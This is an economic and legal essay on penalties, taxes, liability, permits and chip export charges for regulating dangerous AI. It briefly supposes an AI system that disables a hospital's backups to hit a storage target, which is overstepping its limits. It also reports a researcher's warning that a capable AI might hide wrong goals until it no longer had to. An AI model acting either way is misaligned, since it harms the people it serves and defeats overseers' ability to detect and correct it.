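However, public complaints may not show what most firms think. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen recommend anonymous surveys to learn firms' views apart from the political debate, since a business can think a regulator is both tough and fair.

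The trap is a problem for the argument that governments should condemn harmful conduct more strongly when fines are too small. Condemnation can make a modest penalty more effective if managers and politicians already accept that the conduct is wrong, but otherwise it may leave the regulator without the power to impose any serious penalty. An AI regulator would probably find wide support for condemning a company that lied about a dangerous test result, but much less for condemning one that filed a report two days late.

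Companies can also lobby before a regulator exists. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the final law cut both amounts by 90%. Lobbying may not have been the only reason, since the governor also wanted the law to be closer to California's.

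### Penalties for managers

Shareholders bear a company's fine, but the manager who broke the law to meet a target may already have collected a bonus and moved to another job. Punishing managers directly avoids this problem, and it is easier to condemn a person than a company.

Managers who are caught can lose a great deal. In a companion study of accounting fraud, Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible. By the time enforcement ended, 93 percent had lost their jobs and 28 percent faced criminal charges. The evidence on company directors is mixed. Karpoff and colleagues cite two papers that found little sign that directors' reputations suffered when their firms were accused of fraud, and a third that found outside directors lost seats on other companies' boards.

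Prison is rarer for pollution, but courts do use it. According to figures that Karpoff, Lott and Rankine cite, the US Department of Justice obtained 686 guilty pleas or convictions for environmental crimes between 1983 and 1993, and courts imposed more than 388 years of imprisonment. That averages less than seven months per conviction, though some defendants were companies, which can't go to prison.

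These figures cover people who were caught, so they provide little evidence of how many others the penalties deterred. Governments that introduce prison for cartels assume that managers know the law, expect to be caught and jailed if they break it, and weigh this before acting. Parker (2013) challenged these assumptions with a survey of Australian business people and interviews with 25 people who had taken part in cartels. More generally, *Building Better Compliance* quotes a review by leading criminologists who concluded that there was "little known about effective strategies to prevent and control" corporate crime.

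The theoretical case for punishing managers is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. Punishing them also requires showing who was responsible. If twenty people each approved part of a decision to release an AI model, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that any of them knew the model was dangerous. The company may be better able than a prosecutor to find out who was responsible, which is one reason economists give for fining the company and leaving it to discipline its staff.

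### Fines in AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties from January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

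The EU's AI Act sets much higher limits. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to 7 percent or €35 million for practices the Act prohibits. These are mostly uses of AI, such as social scoring, so a developer that mishandled a dangerous model would normally face the lower limit. In both cases, the percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million.

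A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $76,000 a minute. The maximum fines would compare with its revenue as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to take in that amount |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
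| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | $2.8 billion | 26 days |

SB 53 treats a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Even for a company at that threshold, a $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model would add about $77 million a week to a company's revenue ($4 billion a year), and a safety test the company has promised to run would delay the release by a week. If the company cares only about money, a $1 million fine won't make it run the test, even if regulators are certain to find out. California would have to establish 77 separate violations, at $1 million each, to match the gain. Under the EU Act, the maximum fine of $1.2 billion would be enough if the chance of detection were at least one in 15.

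If the test took four months, skipping it would bring in an extra $1.3 billion, slightly more than the company would lose even if it were certain to receive the maximum EU fine. These estimates overstate the gain somewhat because they don't subtract the cost of running the model. They are also based on the maximum fine, which regulators may rarely impose.

The size of the EU's fines for general-purpose models could therefore deter a large company, at least when the gain from breaking a rule is modest and regulators are reasonably likely to notice. But the fines could not match the harm from a catastrophe. If a model helped someone cause $100 billion of damage, a $1.2 billion fine would be just over 1 percent of that.

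The fines in California and New York are too small to deter a large AI company except through publicity. Publicity might work, since the reputational losses in the British evidence didn't depend on the size of the fine. Suppose investors value the AI company at $400 billion. Its reputational loss would be about $9 billion if they reacted as they did when British firms wronged customers or investors, but nothing if they reacted as they did when the victims were outsiders. The $9 billion figure is probably too high, because larger firms tended to lose a smaller share of their value, and a company without publicly traded shares might lose little until it next needed to raise money.

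How much a penalty hurts a company therefore depends largely on what the regulator finds. SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for making false statements about catastrophic risk or breaking its own published framework. Customers and investors rely on such statements when deciding whether to trust the company, so a finding that it lied could do far more damage than the $1 million fine. A finding that it reported an incident late, when only third parties were at risk, might do very little damage beyond the fine.

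The managers who make the decision pay none of these fines. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Their reports could reveal violations that a regulator would otherwise miss, and whether they come forward depends on their consciences rather than on the company's calculation of what a fine would cost.

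## Taxes, permits and liability for dangerous AI

California's, New York's and the EU's AI laws fine a company only if it breaks a rule. A company that follows its published safety framework pays nothing, even if it still exposes strangers to a serious risk. Some economists and lawyers want companies to pay for the risk itself, through taxes, purchased permits or liability for damages.

### What a tax on AI is for

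In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue for taxes that serve three purposes. Like Pigou, they want companies to bear the cost of the harm they do. They also want to compensate people who pay for AI without profiting from it, such as residents whose electricity bills rise when a data centre opens nearby, and to have the industry fund its own oversight. Funding oversight may be the most useful purpose for dangerous capabilities, because governments struggle to compete with private companies to hire people who can test advanced models.

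A tax also has practical advantages. Companies already file tax returns, and governments already audit them. If officials tax something they can measure, such as electricity, they don't have to prescribe how an AI system should work. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, whereas a Senate minority can block most other bills.

Faivre and Cen see taxes as an addition to other rules, and concede that they may be a poor way to deal with harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A tax on discrimination would let a company discriminate as long as it paid, which is what Sandel and other critics of pricing object to. Helping someone attack a hospital looks more like discrimination in this respect than like raising the neighbours' electricity bills.

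Most AI taxes that American politicians have proposed are not meant to reduce dangerous capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require a one-time transfer of shares from large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour working week.

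Taxes on automated labour or electricity could raise a great deal of money without making any model safer. A company that replaces its accountants with software would owe the same tax whether or not the software could also help someone make a biological weapon. A tax on electricity would discourage large training runs, some of which may be dangerous, but it would also reward developers who find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

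Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for AI to encourage that kind of efficiency. They want to cut energy use and help academics and small companies that can't afford large-scale computing. A regulator worried about attacks might see the same efficiency as a threat, because it would let more people build a dangerous model.

### Charging for a 1 in 10,000 risk

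Officials have to estimate the danger itself in order to tax it. Suppose a planned training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that does $10 trillion of harm, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The expected harm, and therefore the Pigouvian charge, is $1 billion.

This is the same calculation as for the firm that stored chemicals in a substandard tank. But engineers can estimate how often tanks rupture from the record of other tanks, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. If the probability could be anything from one in a million to one in a hundred, the right charge could be anything from $10 million to $100 billion. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $10 million in just over two hours, whereas a $100 billion charge would stop almost any project.

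Officials can't solve this by picking the middle estimate. Suppose they think probabilities of one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100 are equally likely. The average is about one in 450, so the tax should be about $22 billion, not the $1 billion that the middle estimate implies. Nine-tenths of the $22 billion comes from the one in 100 estimate. The tax therefore depends mostly on how much weight officials give the highest estimate, which is the one they and developers are likely to disagree about most.

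Even a correct charge leaves some risk. If companies pay for fifty training runs, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

A tax on thousands of small oil spills would raise revenue that roughly matches the harm over time. With these training runs, the government will probably collect $50 billion and see no harm, but if the harm does occur, the revenue will cover only half a percent of the damage.

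The charge would stop runs that were worth less than the risk they created, and an economist could reply that this was its purpose, not paying for the damage. But somebody still has to decide whether a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and a charge per run doesn't limit the number of runs. If AI became more profitable and companies paid for 500 runs, the chance would rise to almost 5 percent.

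### Damages for near misses

A government could avoid estimating the risk in advance by waiting for harm and then making the company pay for it. This is a weak deterrent to catastrophe because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $400 billion that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of doing $10 trillion of harm can expect to lose at most $40 million, or 4 percent of the $1 billion in expected harm. There might also be no working court to hear the case after a catastrophe.

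The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sometimes a small accident reveals that a developer risked a much larger one, too costly for it or any insurer to cover. Weil would let courts add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to make the developer pay for that larger risk too. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

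Suppose an AI system running a hospital's computers disables their backups to meet a storage-saving target, and does $100 million of damage before staff stop it. Investigators conclude that a system with this fault had a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe. The court would award $100 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. A 1 in 10 chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. In general, if *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, and *q* is the probability of a near miss, the punitive damages should be *pH*/*q*. This is the economists' usual formula for a fine, with the chance of a near miss in place of the chance of detection.

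A court has an advantage over a tax official because it can see how the system failed. Damages also apply to systems that misbehave, while a tax on computing power applies to every large system. But the court still has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If one expert said one in a million and another said one in a hundred, the jury would be choosing between damages of $100 million and $1 trillion.

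The proposal also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the hospital accident had been a 1 in 1,000 event, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. And some catastrophes may come without a near miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to. A developer whose system behaved perfectly until the catastrophe would have paid no damages before it.

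Weil's damages would work as a price, though they take the form of a punishment. People usually take punitive damages as a sign that the defendant behaved very badly, but under Weil's proposal a careful developer could owe billions because its activity was dangerous. A jury might refuse to impose such a sum on a company it didn't blame. If juries routinely did so, people might stop seeing punitive damages as a sign of blame, as Coffee feared would happen with criminal convictions.

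Governments could also make developers buy liability insurance, which Shavell studied as a remedy for firms with few assets. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) count compulsory insurance among the measures that work better than damages when a company can't pay for all the harm it does. But they report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

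Requiring a developer to insure fully against a $10 trillion catastrophe would amount to a ban, because no insurer could provide that much cover. If the law required only $10 billion of cover, an insurer would charge about $1 million for a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying out the full amount, and the developer would pay a thousandth of the catastrophe's expected cost. Compulsory insurance is therefore better suited to accidents that cost millions or billions than to the worst ones.

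### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues mainly study honest disagreement about risk. They analyse a single developer that has built an AI system and a population that might use it, over two periods. Each person who uses the system benefits from it but also harms everyone else by an unknown amount.

In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited group of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also does more harm. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

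If each user gains *u* and does harm *h* to each of *N* households, releasing the system is worthwhile only when *u* is greater than *Nh*, leaving aside any harm to the developer. The developer can charge each user up to *u* but ignores the harm to other people, so without intervention it may release a system that does more harm than good.

A regulator could tax the developer for harm after it happens. If the two agree about the risks, the developer expects to pay exactly what the regulator expects the harm to be, and the tax works perfectly. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects to pay less than that, so the tax is too weak.

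Suppose that releasing an AI system would earn a company $100 million but might do $50 billion of harm, and that the company would owe a tax equal to any harm done. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 1 in 100, while the company's managers, who are honest and careful, put it at 1 in 1,000. The managers think they will probably never have to pay the tax and expect it to average $50 million, so they release the system, although the regulator expects the harm to average $500 million.

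The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of $500 million before the release. The managers' opinion of the risk then doesn't affect the bill, and the company keeps the system off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax in advance is enough for the final decision about release. The tax should be zero if the release is worthwhile and equal to all the revenue if it isn't.

The difficulty comes earlier, when the company decides how many testers to include. The regulator's estimate can set what the company pays for each tester, but the company must also judge what it will gain from the results. An optimistic company expects the results to let it sell the system, so it values the test more and wants a bigger one.

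A simplified version of their analysis shows why one tax can't correct this. Suppose that a test on a million people would certainly reveal how harmful the system is. A smaller test succeeds with a probability equal to the square root of its share of that million, so a test on 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of success. The regulator thinks that each tester causes $100 more harm than benefit and that learning the answer is worth $20 million. The best test size is then 10,000 people. A test of that size is worth $2 million on average and causes $1 million in net harm, whereas for a test on 40,000 people both figures would be $4 million.

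The regulator sets a tax that makes each tester cost a company $100. A company that shares the regulator's beliefs tests the system on 10,000 people. A more optimistic company, which thinks the answer is worth $40 million, tests it on 40,000. If the regulator raises the tax until each tester costs $200, the optimistic company cuts its test to 10,000 people, but the other company cuts its own to 2,500.

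If the regulator knew what each company believed, it could charge each a different rate so that both ran tests of the right size. But it can't observe those beliefs, and an optimistic company has a reason to sound worried if it knows its answer will affect its bill. The regulator therefore has to set a single rate for all companies, and most tests will be the wrong size.

### Testing first, then releasing or withdrawing

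Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide in two stages. It first judges the system's expected harm from public information. If the expected harm is low enough, the developer may release the system to everyone. Otherwise, the developer may only test it, on no more people than the regulator allows. After seeing the results, the regulator either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

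In the example, the regulator would limit the test to 10,000 people. Each tester then brings in revenue and adds no tax, so both companies test the system on as many people as the limit allows. The regulator gets the right test from both without knowing what either believes. The policy also works when a company can't pay for the harm it might do. In that case, a tax after the harm fails in both periods, and a tax in advance leads to the right final release but not the right test.

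This resembles the regulatory sandboxes that Britain's financial regulator introduced in 2015, in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers. More than fifty regulators have since adopted them. Companies also sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, and Guerreiro and colleagues see this as the kind of testing their analysis predicts.

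Their result depends on several assumptions. They judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so an overly fearful regulator would withdraw useful systems and this would still count as the best policy in their analysis. They also assume that no developer is more worried than the regulator. If one were, an upper limit on testers wouldn't make it run a large enough test.

The paper also compares its policy with a particular kind of tax, one that charges the same amount for each user. An appendix shows that a tax with a sudden jump could match the policy by confiscating a developer's revenue whenever the developer departs from what the regulator wants. By Cooter's definition this is hardly a price, since the developer can't choose to do a little more and pay a little more. The finding therefore supports drawing a line, which the regulator could enforce with money or by other means. An ordinary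 tax may do well in other circumstances. The paper accepts that damages work when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two mostly agree, and courts can make companies pay.

For dangerous capabilities, the more worrying assumption in the analysis is that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so testing a system on 1 percent of the population does 1 percent as much harm as releasing it to everyone. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single malicious tester might be enough to cause the harm. The regulator would therefore have to control who the testers are as well as how many there are.

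The policy also requires the developer to be able to withdraw the system. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw it, so there is no second stage. Guerreiro and colleagues would then allow the release only if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harm.

The harm could also begin before any customer uses the system. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, said on Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity* podcast that he worries more about how companies use new models inside the company, especially if they use them to build more capable ones. He was discussing a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an American body that would examine models for about 30 days before release. The industry would fund it through membership dues, as US brokers fund their own regulator. Larsen tentatively supported the idea, but wanted the examination to start as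 soon as a company began using a model internally.

### Permits for computing power

A cap on the number of risky projects would prevent companies from paying for 500 training runs and raising the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent. Most proposals would cap computing power, because officials can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might do.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a permit system modelled on the EU's carbon market. Governments would auction permits for computing power, weighted by risk, to give developers a financial reason to make their systems safer and submit to independent evaluation. The revenue could pay for auditors and AI infrastructure in poorer countries.

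The weights would reward safety, which a plain tax on chips would not. But to decide that one project needs twice as many permits as another, officials would have to judge how dangerous each is likely to be, which counting chips was supposed to avoid. The estimates in the earlier example differed by a factor of 10,000. Officials could make the task easier by basing the weights on precautions they can check, such as whether outside experts have tested the model. This would be in line with Cooter's rule, which relies on knowing what developers should do rather than how much harm each system will cause.

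### What the permits in *AI 2040* allow

The most ambitious permit scheme appears in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the policy it describes, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

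The permits cover robots and computing hardware. The countries in the agreement allow production of each to grow no more than fourfold a year, and they confine AI-run industry to special zones where inspectors can monitor it. In 2032, the United States is capped at 80 million robots and the computing power of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies want more than the caps allow, so a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, but they may be referring to the growth of the economy rather than of the hardware.

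The blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* proposes that governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay their citizens a dividend. At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, or nearly $50,000 for each American, which is close to the scenario's $45,000 dividend for that year. Reserve gives later figures of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. In the scenario, the dividend would replace wages for most people, since only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the late 2030s.

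Bidding sets the price of a permit, so no official has to choose between $10 million and $100 billion. But governments still have to decide how much hardware is safe.

Plan A limits the hardware partly in case the agreement breaks down. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if countries started racing again after several years, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and AI would improve that much faster. Plan A therefore also calls for destroying data centres built since the agreement if it collapses.

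No permit would allow a company to do the most dangerous research. The agreement forbids what its supporters call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design more and more capable successors. In the mid-2030s, governments also pause development once AI is better than top human experts, and buying permits does not exempt a company from the pause. Companies have to publish their research, and inspectors monitor data centres to make sure that nobody is secretly training a more capable model.

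Plan A therefore lets companies pay for more robots and chips, which are useful and become dangerous mainly in very large numbers. It prohibits them from training a system beyond the agreed level, because the planners think a single such system could cause a catastrophe. This is close to Coffee's division between conduct the law should price and conduct it should forbid.

### Objections to the plan

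Limits on hardware won't help much if someone discovers how to build a very capable system with little hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably make such a discovery and publish it. He wanted governments to restrict the sharing of advanced AI research, as the United States has restricted information about military radar. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their findings.

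Another commenter replied that this was overstated, because the plan includes serious attempts to slow such discoveries. A third estimated that about 90 percent of progress in AI methods depends on having a lot of computing power, so a small group would be unlikely to make the breakthrough. The objector's own proposal was also questioned, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an efficient method, each could run it without the other finding out.

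Apparently one of the plan's creators replied that restricting research would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. The same person said the team had included a nearly complete pause on AI, called Plan S, as an alternative that "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo has also suggested a simpler limit, under which companies would have to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and could use only 20 percent for research.

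A high permit price also gives companies a reason to cheat. If a robot permit costs $200,000, a factory that hides a thousand robots saves $200 million. For computing power, the planners answer that about 99 percent of what matters for AI is in large data centres, which countries can declare and inspect. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the monitoring equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips might still exist, but the planners think it would fall behind projects that operate openly.

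Consumer electronics could become a gap in this system. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the plan leaves them alone unless their production seems likely to roughly double. Governments might then have to cap consumer chips as well, or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't be used to train AI.

The countries would also have to agree on how to divide the permits. If permits were allocated by population, China would get about four times as many as the United States. If they were allocated by how many robots each country already had, the United States might object, because China has more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more broadly that the plan contains only half an agreement, because it explains in detail how governments would observe each other's computing power but lacks procedures for making decisions together.

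The planners put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he offers the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes to ban data centres or weaken safety rules, voters can ask whether the result would be at least as good as under Plan A.

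## Selling licences to export AI chips to China

No government has adopted anything like Plan A, but the United States has already taken money for permission to sell AI hardware that it had restricted for national security reasons. The buyers are Chinese companies, and the main seller is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The government asked for 15 percent of the revenue from one chip and later 25 percent of the value of a better one.

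### From a ban to a share of the revenue

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall just within the limits. In CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, the trade specialist William Reinsch recalls a similar response in 1983, when the United States put a tariff on Japanese motorcycles with engines above 700 cc. Within a few months, manufacturers were selling motorcycles with 695 cc engines. This fits Cooter's view that people respond strongly to where a legal line lies.

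In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip too. In July it said it would allow them again as part of a deal with Beijing, and on 11 August Trump told reporters that Nvidia would pay the US government a share of the revenue. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, he had asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, for 20 percent, and they settled on 15. The same rate applied to a chip made by AMD, a smaller rival. Some lawyers at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, learned of the deal from the press. One official there said the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

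In December 2025 Trump extended the arrangement to the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, and raised the rate to 25 percent. His administration put the arrangement into law through a licensing rule and a tariff that took effect on 15 January 2026.

### Why the chips pass through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so sellers have no commercial reason to send chips bound for China through the United States, but the licensing rule gives them a legal one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presume that they will refuse a licence for the H200 and instead judge applications case by case, but only for exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still presume refusal if the chips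 would go to China from anywhere else. An independent laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States.

Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, imposes a 25 percent duty on the chips when they enter the United States (Federal Register, 2026). It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, factories and public bodies, so the duty applies almost only to chips on their way to another country. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim on goods they later export.

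An import duty is a strange way to charge for an export. Trump probably used one because Congress has barred fees for export licences and the Constitution bars taxes on exports, whereas a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In the proclamation he therefore justified the duty by citing American dependence on foreign chips. The United States fully manufactures only about a tenth of the chips it needs. He did not estimate the harm that chips sold to China might do.

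### Limits that no payment lifts

Nvidia's sales must meet other conditions besides payment of the duty. Its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them. Buyers have to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. By November 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

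The rule also sets a performance ceiling just above the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China and never received it.

With limits like these, the duty may have little effect on how many chips Nvidia sells. Suppose an H200 sells for $27,000, customs officers value it at that price, and Nvidia pays $10,000 to have it made. The duty is $6,750, so Nvidia's profit on each chip falls from $17,000 to $10,250. Nvidia would still want to sell every chip the rules allow. The duty would move money from Nvidia to the US Treasury and leave the number of chips in China unchanged. It would reduce sales only if Nvidia could earn more by using the same factory capacity for other chips, or if it raised its price and some buyers dropped out.

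### What the $6,750 measures

The duty on an H200 is a quarter of the chip's value, whereas a Pigouvian tax would depend on the harm the chip might do. If competition cut the price to $20,000, the duty would fall to $5,000, although the chip could still train the same models. A company that used the chip to recommend videos would owe as much as one that used it to find flaws in other countries' software.

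As a rough calculation, suppose officials worried only that 100,000 H200s in China would slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. At $6,750 a chip, the duty comes to $675 million, which equals the expected harm if the chips raise that chance by about 1 in 15,000. If they raise it by 1 in 1,000, the charge should be $100,000 a chip, and if they raise it by one in a million, it should be $100. Trump's proclamation contains no such calculation, and he reached the earlier rate of 15 percent by haggling.

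The administration seems to have relied on the ceiling, the cap and the checks on buyers to control the danger, and on the duty to raise money. The duty therefore resembles a government's share of the profits from an oil concession more than a Pigouvian tax. A defender of the duty could say that price is a fair proxy for danger, because more powerful chips usually cost more, and the H200 did attract a higher rate than the H20. But the administration refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China at all, rather than charging still more for them.

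### The legal dispute

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application for an export licence. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that both the 15 percent and the 25 percent charges break this rule. Vivian Dong is a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which wants someone to challenge the arrangement in court. The government can answer that applicants for an H200 licence pay nothing to the licensing agency. Dong replies that the government has only changed where it collects the money, and she cites Trump's own description of the deal, in which the United States gets 25 percent. A judge would have to decide whether to look past what the government calls the charge, as the Supreme Court did with the health insurance penalty.

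Dong also argues that the charges are taxes, which only Congress can authorise. An agency may charge fees to recover the cost of a service, but a share of Nvidia's sales is unrelated to the cost of reviewing an application. The 1962 trade law lets the president adjust imports, but Trump exempted almost every chip that Americans import for their own use from the duty. With those exemptions, the duty seems unlikely to make the country less dependent on foreign chips.

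The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." Reinsch and Dong note that this ban may cover only goods that leave from American soil, which made it a doubtful objection to the H20 deal, because those chips could go directly from Taiwan to China. The administration taxes H200s as imports when they enter the United States, but they then leave from American soil, which strengthens the case that it is taxing an export. Dong cites an earlier Supreme Court decision against a stamp tax on marine insurance for exported cargo, in which the Court treated the insurance as part of exporting.

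Somebody would have to sue, and Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, didn't expect Nvidia or AMD to do so, since they had agreed to pay. Dong suggests other possible plaintiffs, such as rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers whose orders arrive late. The 2018 law shields most licensing decisions from review, but she thinks a court could still hear a claim that the agency had ignored an explicit prohibition.

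A ban on licence fees also guards against a conflict of interest. Harrell told Export Compliance Daily that the deal created "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to approve dangerous exports. Police departments that rely on forfeited property for funding have the same conflict. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the licensing agency, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. That is consistent with Harrell's warning, but Kessler may have had other reasons to hurry, since the president had publicly backed the sales.

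### "Negotiable for the right fee"

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, thought that if the chips endangered national security, the government should prohibit the sales rather than profit from them. He said the H20 deal showed China and America's allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, worried that the deal would set a precedent that would encourage the government to grant licences. Reinsch wrote that the deal signalled that "U.S. national security is up for sale", and complained that it took the place of a clear statement about which exports were dangerous. Their objection resembles Sandel and Goodin's objection to selling pollution rights.

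An economist could reply that charging for the harm would be better than a ban if a sale might do more good than harm, but the administration didn't defend the payment this way. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which implies there was little harm to charge for. Kessler said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang told an interviewer that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country."

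In Reinsch's longer version of this case, exports help American technology become the world standard and bring in money to develop the next generation of chips. Reinsch himself thought China would build its own technology whether or not it could buy American chips.

These arguments support selling the chips but give no reason to charge for the sales. If each sale strengthens the United States, the government should want more sales, and a 25 percent duty can only discourage them. Trump gave a simpler reason for the charge when he told Huang that he wanted Nvidia to pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release" from the restrictions.

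### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

It is hard to tell from sales figures whether the charge deterred buyers, because China was also restricting purchases to make its companies less dependent on American technology. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The first deliveries under China's own import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

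By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 Nvidia chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that another 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The trade looks smaller in Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. If all of them were H200s at $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, and the duty would have been about $600 million. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $16 billion. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and may be wrong, or Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters.

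Prices in China's unofficial market are better evidence that something other than the duty held sales back. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase was roughly $75,000 per chip, or eleven times the duty. The figure comes from one person's account, and a server contains other expensive parts. Still, a duty of $6,750 per chip was unlikely to deter customers willing to pay such prices.

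On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and was forecasting no more sales of them there. She didn't explain why, but Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* quotes her as telling CNBC that Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, so politics may not have been the only reason.

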